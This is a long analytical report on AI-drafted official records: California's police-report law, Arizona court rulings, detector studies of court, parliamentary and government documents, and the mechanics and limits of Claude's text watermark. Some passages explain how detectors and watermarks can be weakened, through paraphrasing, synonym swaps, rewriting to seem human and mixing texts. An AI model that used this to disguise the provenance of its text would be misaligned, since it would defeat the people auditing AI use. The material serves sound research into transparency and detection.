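Axon has since changed Draft One. In its 2025 newsletter, it announced reports on how many drafts each officer generates, and the *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report" among the auditing features. EFF had warned that Draft One could not comply with the bill then before California's legislature. The retention report suggests that Axon could store drafts without much difficulty once its customers needed them.

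### What California requires

The California Public Defenders Association, which represents lawyers for people who cannot afford their own, sponsored Senate Bill 524. Its executive director, Kate Chatfield, said in a California Senate press release that "too often, police narratives become the default truth". The Assembly passed the bill 50–17 in September 2025 (California Legislature, 2025). Governor Newsom signed it on 10 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*.

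The California Penal Code's *Penal Code section 13663* contains the law's main duties:

| | What the law requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must name every AI program used and state: "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." | Which passages the AI wrote, and which version of the program |
| Signature | The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | Whether the officer checked it against the recording |
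| First draft | The agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the report | Any later drafts the AI produced |
| Audit trail | The agency must record who used the AI and any audio and video used | The transcript, the settings and anything the officer typed in |
| Vendor's use of data | The vendor may share, sell or use police information only for the agency's purposes or under a court order | A separate clause lets the vendor access data to improve accuracy and refine the system |

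The disclosure can go on each page or in the body of the text. Because its wording is fixed, any department should at least be able to find its AI-drafted reports with a keyword search, as Palm Beach did.

California only requires an agency to keep the first AI draft, even if the officer asks for a more detailed one and uses that instead. A lawyer who compares the first draft with the final report might then blame the officer for changes that the AI made.

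The exception for vendors is also wide. Axon (2025) describes a process in which one language model summarises officers' edits to their drafts and another removes personal details. Axon keeps the resulting insights indefinitely. The process could make Draft One more accurate, and California's law seems to allow it. But it would not help someone accused of a crime, who needs to know what one officer changed in one report.

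Which software the law covers is less clear. Its definition of AI starts broadly, then states that the section "applies to" systems that write narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. If an officer typed rough notes into ChatGPT and pasted the reply into a report, the law might not apply, although a court could read the two kinds of system as examples rather than a complete list.

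The section sets no penalty and doesn't tell courts to exclude reports that break its rules. It says that an AI draft is not the officer's statement. Legislators added this in the Assembly, presumably so that a lawyer couldn't accuse an officer of contradicting themselves because the AI had written something different. That is fair, since the officer may have disagreed with the draft from the start.

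In December 2025 the San Diego Police Department (2025) responded to the law by telling its staff not to use any AI program without the department's approval. By July 2026 it was asking companies for information about AI tools for writing reports, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026).

Utah passed a law on AI-written police reports before California did. Its Senate Bill 180 requires a disclaimer and requires the officer to certify that the report is accurate, according to EFF, but it does not require police to keep the draft. In August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for reports, but the state had no law requiring them to disclose its use or keep the drafts, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026).

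### What a saved draft can show

Suppose a Californian officer stops a man with a stolen bicycle and asks what he knew about it. The draft and the final report contain different versions of his answer:

- Draft: "Mr Hall said he learned that the bicycle was stolen after he bought it."
- Final report: "Mr Hall said he knew that the bicycle was stolen when he bought it."

The recording shows the draft was right. The change matters because buying stolen property is generally a crime only if the buyer knows it is stolen. Hall's lawyer can ask the officer why they replaced an accurate sentence with a false and incriminating one.

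If the AI had written the false sentence and the officer had left it in, the final report would be identical. The lawyer would instead complain that the officer had certified the report without checking it properly. If the officer had corrected the AI's mistake, the draft would be good evidence of careful review, and prosecutors would want the court to see it. California's label would be the same in all three cases.

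Hall's lawyer could prove the sentence was false by playing the recording, but would need the draft to find out where the error came from. EFF supported the bill partly because a saved draft lets judges and defence lawyers see which parts of a report came from the officer.

The draft may be the only way to check an observation that a camera can't record. If a report says that a driver smelled of alcohol and the draft has a blank there, the officer must have added that detail. If the detail is already in the draft, the AI may have made it up, or the officer may have typed it in beforehand. A lawyer would need a record of what the officer typed to know which happened, and the audit trail does not have to include one.

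An unchanged draft doesn't show whether the officer checked it. A log of how quickly they signed would help, as it would with a judge, but no log can show whether reading the draft changed what the officer remembers. Officers could reduce this risk by writing down their own account before reading the draft, though California's law doesn't require it.

The law requires the agency to keep the draft but doesn't specify who may see it. A defence lawyer would have to request it through the normal pretrial exchange of evidence. Journalists and researchers have less chance of getting it, because California exempts police reports from its public records law, according to EFF's guide to requesting records.

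That makes it harder to find patterns across many reports. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports* (August 2026), Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union points out that companies selling AI report tools often sell other police equipment, and argues that they may want reports to leave that equipment out or make it look good. Axon, for example, also makes Taser stun guns. If its software tended to play down Taser failures, a lawyer with one client's draft would probably not notice, but someone with a thousand drafts and the matching recordings might.

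### Errors, accuracy and time saved

The best-known error is from Heber City, Utah, where police were trying out Draft One. A television was playing *The Princess and the Frog* during a police call, and the resulting report said the officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel said the department learned from this how important it is to correct AI-generated reports. The mistake was harmless because it was obvious. EFF worries more that the AI could misinterpret a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show he is listening. If it writes that he agreed with the officer, the report could contain a confession he never made.

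In May 2026 the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues published a blind test of 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The 92 police supervisors who reviewed them averaged almost 22 years' experience approving reports. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to SmarterArticles. Those reports were also more complex and harder to read.

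The reviewers could not tell which reports AI had helped to write, so prejudice against AI probably doesn't explain the low scores, and supervisors can't be expected to spot an unlabelled AI report by reading it. But the sample was small, with 20 reports from one tool, and experienced supervisors' ratings don't show how many errors a check against the recording would find.

Companies promise large time savings. According to the technology blog Techdirt, Axon's chief executive has spoken of freeing up a quarter of officers' time. Axon's rival Code Four advertises a 65% cut in report-writing time. EFF described the research available in 2025 as mixed, with some agencies finding no savings. Careful checking uses up some of the time the AI saves, so an officer can save the most time by signing without checking.

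### Two Arizona rulings and the prosecutors' response

No California court appears to have published a ruling on the new law by early December 2026. The first notable disputes over labelled reports came from Arizona, where Daniel Fenzel, a Maricopa County court commissioner, considered two of them in November.

In the first, a state trooper had arrested a man for drunk driving after allegedly seeing him drive at over 100 miles an hour. The trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that the trooper had used an AI tool called Truleo. According to the notice, everything in the report was "based solely on the officer's account" (Henderson, 2026, *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

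Fenzel released the man, saying the court could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the allegations and so could not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest. The prosecution could still go ahead, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026). The man then missed his next court date.

Fenzel's reasoning resembles that of the appeal chamber in Esquel, which annulled a conviction because it did not know who had written the judge's reasons. Fenzel's concern was better founded, because a court can assess a legal argument by reading it but can't tell from a sentence about the smell of alcohol whether anyone smelled it. Still, he could have asked the trooper to confirm the main facts under oath, which would have taken a few minutes.

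California's label would not have helped Fenzel, because "either fully or in part" is vaguer than the Arizona notice. The first AI draft might have answered his question, but only if the police had sent it to the court with the report. California's law lets police keep the draft in their own files, where a judge ruling soon after an arrest is unlikely to see it.

AI had less influence on the second ruling, which concerned a woman accused of holding a knife in front of a relative during a family dispute. The officer had disclosed using Draft One. Fenzel rejected the felony charge mainly because, by the report's own account, the woman had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the relative. He found probable cause for two lesser charges, but gave the report limited weight because it did not show how much AI had contributed, according to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office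 Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

In both cases, disclosing the use of AI made the officer's report less persuasive. Fenzel would probably have found probable cause if the trooper had left out the notice. A California officer who noticed this might be tempted to omit the label, which would violate the agency's policy but carry no penalty under the new law.

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses all police narratives written with AI, though it said in its memo that it hopes to rely on them in future. In Michigan, where a small but growing number of departments use such tools, the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution, according to ABC 10 News' *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026). A refusal like King County's depends on officers admitting that they used AI, because if experienced supervisors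 can't recognise AI-assisted reports, prosecutors probably can't either.

In Maricopa County, prosecutors emailed police a suggested disclosure on 10 November and admitted in the email that they did not know exactly what judges wanted (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). Their template says that the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid", for tasks such as grammar and formatting, and that all the facts came from the officer's own investigation.

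That would be accurate for an officer who asked a chatbot to tidy up their notes. But Draft One writes the whole first narrative and selects what to include from the recording. An officer who put the template on a Draft One report would give the court a false account of how they wrote it.

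## Counting undisclosed AI text in court, parliamentary and agency documents

Most of the cases described so far came to light because someone made a visible mistake, as in Esquel and Mississippi, or chose to reveal the AI use, as in Porto Alegre. These cases show that AI text gets into official records, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, researchers have run AI-text detectors on thousands of court, parliamentary and government documents, most of which have nothing obviously wrong with them.

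### Why known incidents are a biased sample

Suppose a country's courts issue 1,000 AI-drafted rulings in a year. Fifty cite a case that does not exist, and lawyers notice 20 of those. Nobody suspects AI in the other 980 rulings. Someone who studied only the known incidents would count 20 AI-drafted rulings, all with false citations, when there were 1,000 and only 5% cited a nonexistent case.

Real incidents also overrepresent careless users, as well as records that somebody had a reason to check. Mississippi's lawyers read Wingate's order closely because it blocked their state's law, but few people would look up every fact in a minister's routine statement.

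Trends in incidents are hard to interpret too. The number of Canadian decisions about fictitious citations depends on how many people used AI, how often it invented something and how carefully the courts checked. If newer models invent fewer cases, incidents could become rarer while AI drafting becomes more common. Voluntary disclosures, by contrast, probably overrepresent successes, because people prefer to announce them. Birss and Rosário, for example, were both pleased with what ChatGPT had written.

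A detector examines every document in a sample, including the accurate ones, so it avoids these problems, though it makes mistakes of its own.

### British ministers' statements and Swedish motions

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for text from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, in British and Swedish parliamentary documents. The British documents are written statements, in which ministers announce decisions or report to Parliament. The Swedish ones are motions, which are proposals by members of parliament. The paper's tables label both as motions, so a reader could easily mistake the British results for findings about proposals from ordinary MPs.

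Studies that the paper cites found that people recognise AI text about as accurately as if they were guessing, and the police supervisors also could not pick out the AI-assisted reports. The researchers therefore built a detector. They took 1,400 texts in each language from 2014 to 2020, before chatbots were in general use. Google's Gemini summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary, much as a politician might start from a few key points. For half of the British AI examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote the full text instead. This gave the researchers human and AI texts on the same subjects.

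Their program gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The starting weight is:

weight = (AI count − human count) ÷ (AI count + human count)

The counts are how often the word or pair appears in the AI examples and in the human ones. A word that appears 30 times in the AI examples and 10 times in the human ones starts with a weight of +0.5, and a word that appears only in the human ones starts at −1. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes on the examples. To classify a new passage, it adds up the weights of the words and pairs in it, plus a constant, and labels the passage AI if the total is zero or more and human otherwise.

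A few telltale words rarely decide the result. One AI-written sentence in the paper scored 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which the human writers preferred, lowered the score to 8.8, and replacing several more words with synonyms lowered it to 2.9, which still counts as AI. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the sentence more human, it produced a much shorter version that scored just below zero. Someone could probably hide their use of AI with some effort.

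The program wrongly classified as AI 6.2% of the human-written British paragraphs and 4.3% of the Swedish ones in a test on paragraphs it had not seen before. Those rates are too high for judging a long document paragraph by paragraph. If errors were independent, a human-written statement with ten paragraphs would have a 47% chance of at least one false positive at the 6.2% rate. The researchers therefore ignored any paragraph that scored within 5 points of zero for English or 7 for Swedish. In a separate count, they scored each document as a whole.

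They then applied the program to 4,209 British statements and 13,565 Swedish motions published from 2021 onwards. These are the shares that it flagged as AI-written:

| UK year | At least one paragraph | Whole statement | Swedish session | At least one paragraph | Whole motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.35% | 0.13% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 3.51% | 0.13% | 2021–22 | 0.99% | 0.03% |
| 2023 | 4.44% | 0.13% | 2022–23 | 1.66% | 0.11% |
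| 2024 | 6.09% | 0.29% | 2023–24 | 4.06% | 1.85% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 0.23% | 2024–25 | 7.99% | 4.73% |
| 2026 (to April) | 15.45% | 2.12% | 2025–26 (to April) | 9.43% | 6.47% |

The researchers warn against comparing the two countries, because the languages differ and so does the quality of AI text in each. The trend within each country is more informative, and both trends are upward.

They also searched the documents for "AI", the names of popular chatbots and terms such as "language model", and read the matches. None of the documents disclosed that its author had used AI. The search terms were English, so the search would have missed a Swedish note that mentioned a *språkmodell* without naming a product, but such notes are probably rare. The researchers call the lack of disclosure an "egregious violation" of the guidance on labelling AI-assisted text, which seems too strong for non-binding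 advice.

### Why a flag is weak evidence against one author

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so nearly all the British statements flagged in 2021 must be false positives. They amount to about 24 in every 1,000 statements. In 2026 the program flagged about 155 in every 1,000. If it still makes mistakes at the same rate, about 24 of those 155, or 15%, are false. (The true figure would be slightly lower, because a statement that AI really did help to write can't be a false positive.)

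In 2023, by contrast, the program flagged 44 statements in every 1,000, and by the same calculation more than half of those flags would be false. An identical paragraph with the same score would be much better evidence of AI use in 2026 than in 2023, because AI drafting had become more common. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the thing being tested for is, as well as on the test's accuracy.

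Errors that recur every year raise each year's figure by about the same amount, so they can't explain a rise from 2.35% to 15.45%. The results are therefore good evidence of a trend, but much weaker evidence against any particular minister. The 15% is an average over everyone flagged, and for a minister who never uses AI, every flag is false. If errors are independent, the program would have about a 70% chance of flagging at least one of 50 statements by such a minister. But the errors may not be independent. The program could repeatedly flag someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, and an accuser might mistake the repetition for proof.

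The assumption of a steady error rate may also be wrong. The British rate rose from 2.35% to 3.51% in 2022, when ministers could have used ChatGPT for only one month. This may be chance, or the subjects and authors may have changed. If 3.51% is the better estimate of the error rate, about 23% of the 2026 flags are false. The error rate could also have risen since then, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

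All of the AI examples came from recent models, so the program may miss text from the chatbots people used in 2023. This could also exaggerate the trend, because part of the jump between 2025 and 2026 might come from ministers' offices switching to models that the program recognises better. Still, at least some of the rise probably reflects a real increase in AI use.

The whole-document count is less vulnerable to false positives. In the earliest period for each country, the program wrongly flagged only one document. By the same arithmetic, about 6% of the British whole-document flags in 2026 would be false, and fewer than 1% of the Swedish ones in 2025–26. But this method will often miss a statement in which AI wrote only two or three paragraphs. A stricter cutoff for paragraphs, ignoring scores within 10 points of zero, would have removed nearly all the false positives from the 2021 British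 statements, but it would have left 18% of those statements unclassified.

### Complaints in American federal courts

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) tested complaints, the documents that begin lawsuits, for AI text. They drew 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram, a commercial detector. Its maker, Pangram Labs, gave them access. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1.0% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18.0% from early 2026.

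False positives are a much smaller problem here. One error in 800 is a rate of about 0.1%, so fewer than 1% of the 2026 flags would be false. Even if the true error rate was 0.7%, about the highest that this result makes plausible, only about 4% would be false. The 18% is less precise than it looks because the sample is small. It represents 36 complaints out of 200, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

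Shah and Levy counted a complaint if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had generated it. Their figure therefore doesn't measure how much of each complaint AI wrote, and it includes AI text whether or not the filer disclosed it.

Shah and Levy write that they sampled complaints that were "either pro se or represented", meaning filed without a lawyer or with one. Press accounts disagree about whose complaints these were. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* presents the results as evidence about pro se filings. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* is closer, reporting that one in five complaints now contains AI text, without limiting this to people who represent themselves.

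Shah and Levy could not sample all complaints. They used a public archive of documents that users upload from the courts' paid system, and those users are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. Complaints by people without lawyers are therefore underrepresented. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, as Shah and Levy suspect, the true share for all complaints is higher than 18%.

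Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* also wrongly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by people without lawyers, but it raises several serious objections. One is that Shah and Levy relied on a single working paper for Pangram's accuracy, and that paper had not tested the detector on legal text. Pangram wrongly flagged at most one of the 800 older complaints, which are legal text, and this removes much of the concern. The result is less reassuring for people without lawyers, because they filed relatively few of the complaints in the sample. The response cites Stanford research that found detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers, who may well be more common in that group.

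Detectors also miss AI text. In one study, paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. Such misses are a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 18%, but they would make it too low.

Shah and Levy also found that people without lawyers accounted for 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding prisoners' cases, compared with about 11% over the previous two decades. They think AI is part of the reason, though they say they can't prove it. The response mainly criticizes this explanation, pointing to rising household debt and to cuts at federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf. It also notes that the share grew from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012.

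*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) found no such increase. In the 89 districts it covers, the share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, despite the financial crisis. It has since risen most in types of lawsuit that need a lot of drafting, as one would expect if AI were helping. Hardship and politics may still have contributed, but they can't easily explain the finding that matters for official records, which is that more of the complaints read like AI text.

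A second study, Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026), analysed 12,842 complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025, all filed by people without lawyers. They came from civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases brought under other statutes. Cohen-Sasson gave each complaint a score based on three features that are more common in AI text: sentences of similar length, a high density of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. He did not use a commercial detector.

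None of these features alone proves AI use, and some people wrote that way long before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson therefore measured the share of complaints that scored highly before ChatGPT's release and subtracted it from the share afterward. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a court's standard form and 4.3 points among those on the forms, which leave less room for AI prose. With a looser or stricter cutoff, the increase for complaints without a form ranged from 15.4 to 10.3 points. The share of complaints in which all three features appeared strongly rose from about 2% to 8%.

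The increase across all the complaints in his sample was 9.8 points. Shah and Levy's figures for 2023 to 2025, when most of the later complaints in his sample were filed, average 5%. The higher figure in his sample fits their suspicion that people without lawyers use AI more, but the two methods differ too much for a firm comparison.

The high-scoring complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. Counting citations doesn't show whether the cited cases exist. Among finished cases, courts dismissed 61% of the high-scoring complaints and 54% of the rest. AI might help people bring weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI makes complaints worse. Many of the recent cases are still pending, so the dismissal rates may change.

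### Government documents with almost no AI text

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran Pangram on 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources for *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, presented at a workshop in July 2026. They compared the average share of text that Pangram flagged in documents from 2021 with the shares for 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026. An average of 10% could mean that AI wrote a tenth of every document, or all of one document in ten.

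Pangram helped fund the study and stands to gain if researchers treat its product as a good way to monitor governments. The scores for 2021 offer some protection against bias, because they were at or near zero for every source and don't depend on the company's own claims. But they show only that false positives were rare, not how much AI text Pangram misses, which is a particular worry for Chinese, where independent testing is limited.

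By 2026, four sources scored clearly above zero: the Chinese army's newspaper (14%), China's internet regulator (13%), its science ministry (11%) and *Military Review*, a US Army journal (10%). News from DARPA, the American defence research agency, scored 8%, but this was based on only 13 documents and could be chance.

The most important American source for binding records is the *Federal Register*, the daily journal in which agencies publish rules, proposed rules and notices. Atkinson and O'Bryan's sample from it contained too little AI text to distinguish from none. Their detailed results give an average of 1% for 2026, with a margin of error from 0% to 3%. They write that the journal shows "no signal at all", which is too strong, since Pangram flagged about half of an April notice in which the Department of Health and Human Services reorganised its information technology office.

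The paper concludes that AI text in China appears closer to policymaking, partly because of the internet regulator's high score. But that score combines the regulator's rules with its news and commentary, and both heavily flagged examples in the paper are commentaries on new policies. Formal instruments from China's State Council, its central government, scored 1%, and ministry documents scored close to zero. In both countries, the documents most like binding records contained very little detectable AI text. Officials may keep AI away from legal drafting, or their lawyers may rewrite what it produces. Pangram may also be worse at recognising AI in stiff, formulaic prose.

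### The US Transportation Department's plan

The low score for the *Federal Register* is surprising because ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. At a demonstration in December 2025, more than 100 employees heard that Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to one attendee. At a later meeting, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said "We want good enough," according to the meeting notes, and that it should take no more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini.

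In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulation itself. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration. The rule was still unpublished, and ProPublica did not identify it.

The plan and the low score can both be accurate. Atkinson and O'Bryan collected only *Federal Register* documents that mention AI or related terms, so a rule on aircraft maintenance or gas pipelines would normally have been left out. They stopped collecting on 25 April 2026, and Zerzan's target was to have a draft ready for White House review within 30 days, with publication later. They also truncated documents at 50,000 characters, which affected about a third of those from the *Federal Register*. Their result is therefore almost no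 evidence about whether the department went ahead. A better test would compare the scores of all rules the department has proposed since December 2025, whatever their subject, with those of its rules from before ChatGPT.

Since then, concern has grown about whether AI-drafted rules would survive a legal challenge. In July, Newhouse's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reported fears that AI would make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. In August, former federal officials warned that courts might overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). There still seems to be no public count of the rules agencies have drafted with AI.

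Federal rules must rest on reasoned decision-making, and an agency sets out its reasons in a rule's preamble. The presenter at the December demonstration reportedly dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad" that Gemini could write. If the department uses Gemini this way, a company challenging a rule could argue, as the appeal chamber did in Esquel, that the stated reasons were not the agency's own.

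The company would need better evidence than a detector's result. If AI had drafted 1% of federal rules, and a detector caught every one of them but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the others, about a third of the flagged rules would be false positives. The agency's drafts and its instructions to Gemini would be far more useful to a court, if the agency had kept them.

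## The watermark in Claude's text

A style detector can only estimate whether AI wrote a text, because nobody put a signal in the text for it to find. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began watermarking text from new models, as its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. The company did this to comply with the European Union's AI Act. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it by region, so a draft that a law clerk in Mississippi gets from a current Claude model should carry the watermark.

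The watermark is evidence only about where a text came from. If Claude summarised one real case and one it had invented, both summaries would carry the mark.

### How the tournament works

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (*Nature*, 2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token a probability, then normally uses a random number to choose one. For example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely after "The weather today was cold and", and it hardly matters which one the model picks.

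SynthID-Text replaces the random number with a procedure that someone who has the key can partly reconstruct later:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a number called a seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a tournament. Without the key, these scores look random.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. A three-round tournament has eight candidates.
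4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The final winner becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the seed before each token, works out the scores of the token that follows, and averages them:

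Score = (1 ÷ mT) × Σₜ Σᵢ gᵢ(xₜ, rₜ)

Here T is the number of tokens, m is the number of rounds, and gᵢ(xₜ, rₜ) is the score in round i of token xₜ, given the seed rₜ. In text that Claude did not write, each score is effectively a coin flip, so the average should be close to 0.5. In marked text it should be higher, because high-scoring tokens tend to win. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, an explainer on a science blog, gives the formula for how surprising an average is, in standard deviations:

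z = (Score − 0.5) ÷ √(1 ÷ 4mT)

In theory, a detector with a z cutoff of 2.33 would flag about 1% of unmarked texts.

### Whether the watermark makes the writing worse

For any one seed, the tournament favours some words over others, but the seed changes constantly. Dathathri and colleagues showed that if each match has two candidates, every word is exactly as likely, averaged over all seeds, as it would have been without a watermark. The software leaves the watermark off when the same four tokens come up again in a response, because repeating the same preference could damage the text.

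Google tested the method on real users by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within the range expected by chance. In a smaller test, people compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers from Gemma, an open Google model, to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Watermarking slowed Gemma by less than 1%.

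These results are convincing for ordinary chat, but a thumbs-up is a crude measure for legal drafting, where a single word can change someone's rights. The published method does not check whether a word choice matters legally. If a model gives "may" and "shall" similar probabilities, the tournament could choose between them. The user would be no worse off, because without a watermark an ordinary random number would have made the choice.

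In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested Google's published watermarking software on two open models. The watermark made no more difference to prose than changing the random seed. On computer code, it lowered one model's correctness by three percentage points, and its effect on the other was too small to measure. They could not run the same test on Claude because Anthropic has not released matching samples of marked and unmarked output. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but its article gives no figures.

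### Why legal text is hard to mark

A watermark only works where the model has a choice of words. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work, and the word after *Principia* has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't affect it.

A simplified one-round tournament shows how much this matters. Suppose the software draws two candidates for each word, and each distinct word is equally likely to score 0 or 1. Let c be the chance that the two candidates are the same.

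- If both draws are the same word, there is no contest, and the winner scores 0.5 on average.
- If the words differ, the winner scores 0 only when both candidates do, which happens a quarter of the time. The winner therefore scores 0.75 on average.

Together these give an average of 0.5c + 0.75(1 − c), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.25(1 − c). The watermark thus raises the average by 0.25(1 − c). For T words of unmarked text, the average has a standard deviation of 0.5 ÷ √T. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the strength of the signal:

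signal = 0.5(1 − c) × √T standard deviations

If the model gives two words a 50% chance each, c is 0.5. If it gives one word a 95% chance and the other 5%, c is about 0.9. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026), which restates the theory behind SynthID-Text, relates the probability c to collision entropy, −log c, which measures how unpredictable the next word is.

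With c at 0.5, 200 words give a signal of about 3.5 standard deviations. With c at 0.9, the same signal requires about 5,000 words, because a fifth as much choice means 25 times as much text is needed. The table also shows how often a detector using the 1% cutoff would catch the text.

| Length | Signal when c = 0.5 | Chance of detection | Signal when c = 0.9 | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
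| 60 words | 1.9 | 34% | 0.4 | 3% |
| 200 words | 3.5 | 89% | 0.7 | 5% |
| 1,000 words | 7.9 | Nearly 100% | 1.6 | 23% |
| 5,000 words | 17.7 | Nearly 100% | 3.5 | 89% |

The real system should need fewer words than this, because its 30 rounds extract more evidence from each word. But each round uses up some of the unpredictability in the model's choice of words, and extra rounds can't help where only one word is possible. Dathathri and colleagues add that the next word tends to be more predictable in more advanced models, which makes the watermark weaker.

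Much of the wording in legal documents allows little choice. A quotation from a statute has to match the statute, and the names of the parties, the case number and the standard phrases of an order are almost fixed. Because the software leaves the watermark off when a four-token sequence recurs, boilerplate that appears several times in one draft carries even less of it. A one-paragraph order denying a motion is short and formulaic, so a detector would probably miss the watermark even if Claude wrote every word. The European Union's code of practice doesn't require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens because there is too little signal, according to *Provenance, Not Proof*, an article from the United Nations University. A detector is more likely to find the watermark in a long judgment's summary of the evidence or explanation of its reasons, where there are many ways to write each sentence.

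Mixing Claude's text with a person's also weakens the signal. In the one-round example with c at 0.5, if Claude wrote 200 words of a 2,000-word judgment, the signal for the whole document would be only about 1.1, because the other 1,800 words add noise. A court could test each section separately, as the Esquel judges might have wanted to do with point IV. But if a judge wrote all 20 sections of a judgment without AI, testing each one at a 1% false positive rate would give an 18% chance of at least one false hit.

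### What a hit proves

If the detector finds the mark, Claude was probably involved with the text at some point. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni gives an example in GeekWire. If he writes a memo and asks Claude to condense it, the result carries the mark even though every idea in it is his.

A positive test also doesn't show who used Claude. In the Georgia divorce case, the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order that the judge signed. If that lawyer had used a marked model, a test of the order would have been positive, and someone might have blamed the judge. A judge who copied several pages from a Claude-written brief would also transfer the mark to the judgment without having used Claude.

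Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor the key contains anything about the user, their organisation or their chats. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this. A company that gave each customer a different key could tell which customer a text came from by checking which key matched it, and no outside test would reveal the separate keys. There is no evidence that Anthropic does this, but a court that uses Claude for confidential drafts has to trust Anthropic's statement.

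The watermark doesn't show whether a person reviewed the text. A test would give the same result whether a clerk pasted in a draft unread or spent a day checking every fact and citation and then kept the wording. In Esquel, detecting the watermark in point IV would only have confirmed what the chatbot's leftover sentence had already made clear. It would not have helped the appeal judges with their question, which was whether Richeri had reasoned for himself.

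A hit could still be a reason to ask questions. If the intern in Judge Neals's chambers had used a watermarked model and pasted in enough of its prose, a test before the opinion came out might have led someone to ask how it was drafted and then check the quotations.

### Proofreading, translation and later editing

After Anthropic's announcement, the radio host Erick Erickson worried that his writing would carry the watermark because he used Claude to proofread it. Etzioni thought Erickson could be safe. When Claude only fixes punctuation, it has to reproduce the author's words, so the watermark can only affect the few places where Claude makes a correction.

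The risk depends on how much Claude rewrites. With c at 0.5, the one-round formula gives a signal of about 0.6 if Claude rewrites 5% of a 2,000-word judgment, which is far too weak to detect, and about 3.4 if it rewrites 30%, which is probably enough. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warned that press offices could put an AI signature on their documents just by using Claude to clean them up. That is true of a thorough clean-up, but a signature is unlikely if Claude only corrects a few commas.

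A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word. This could mislead people in a bilingual system such as Canada's federal courts. A judge might write a ruling in French without any AI, and the English version could test positive because a translator used Claude. The result would be correct, but it would be no evidence about who wrote the judge's reasons.

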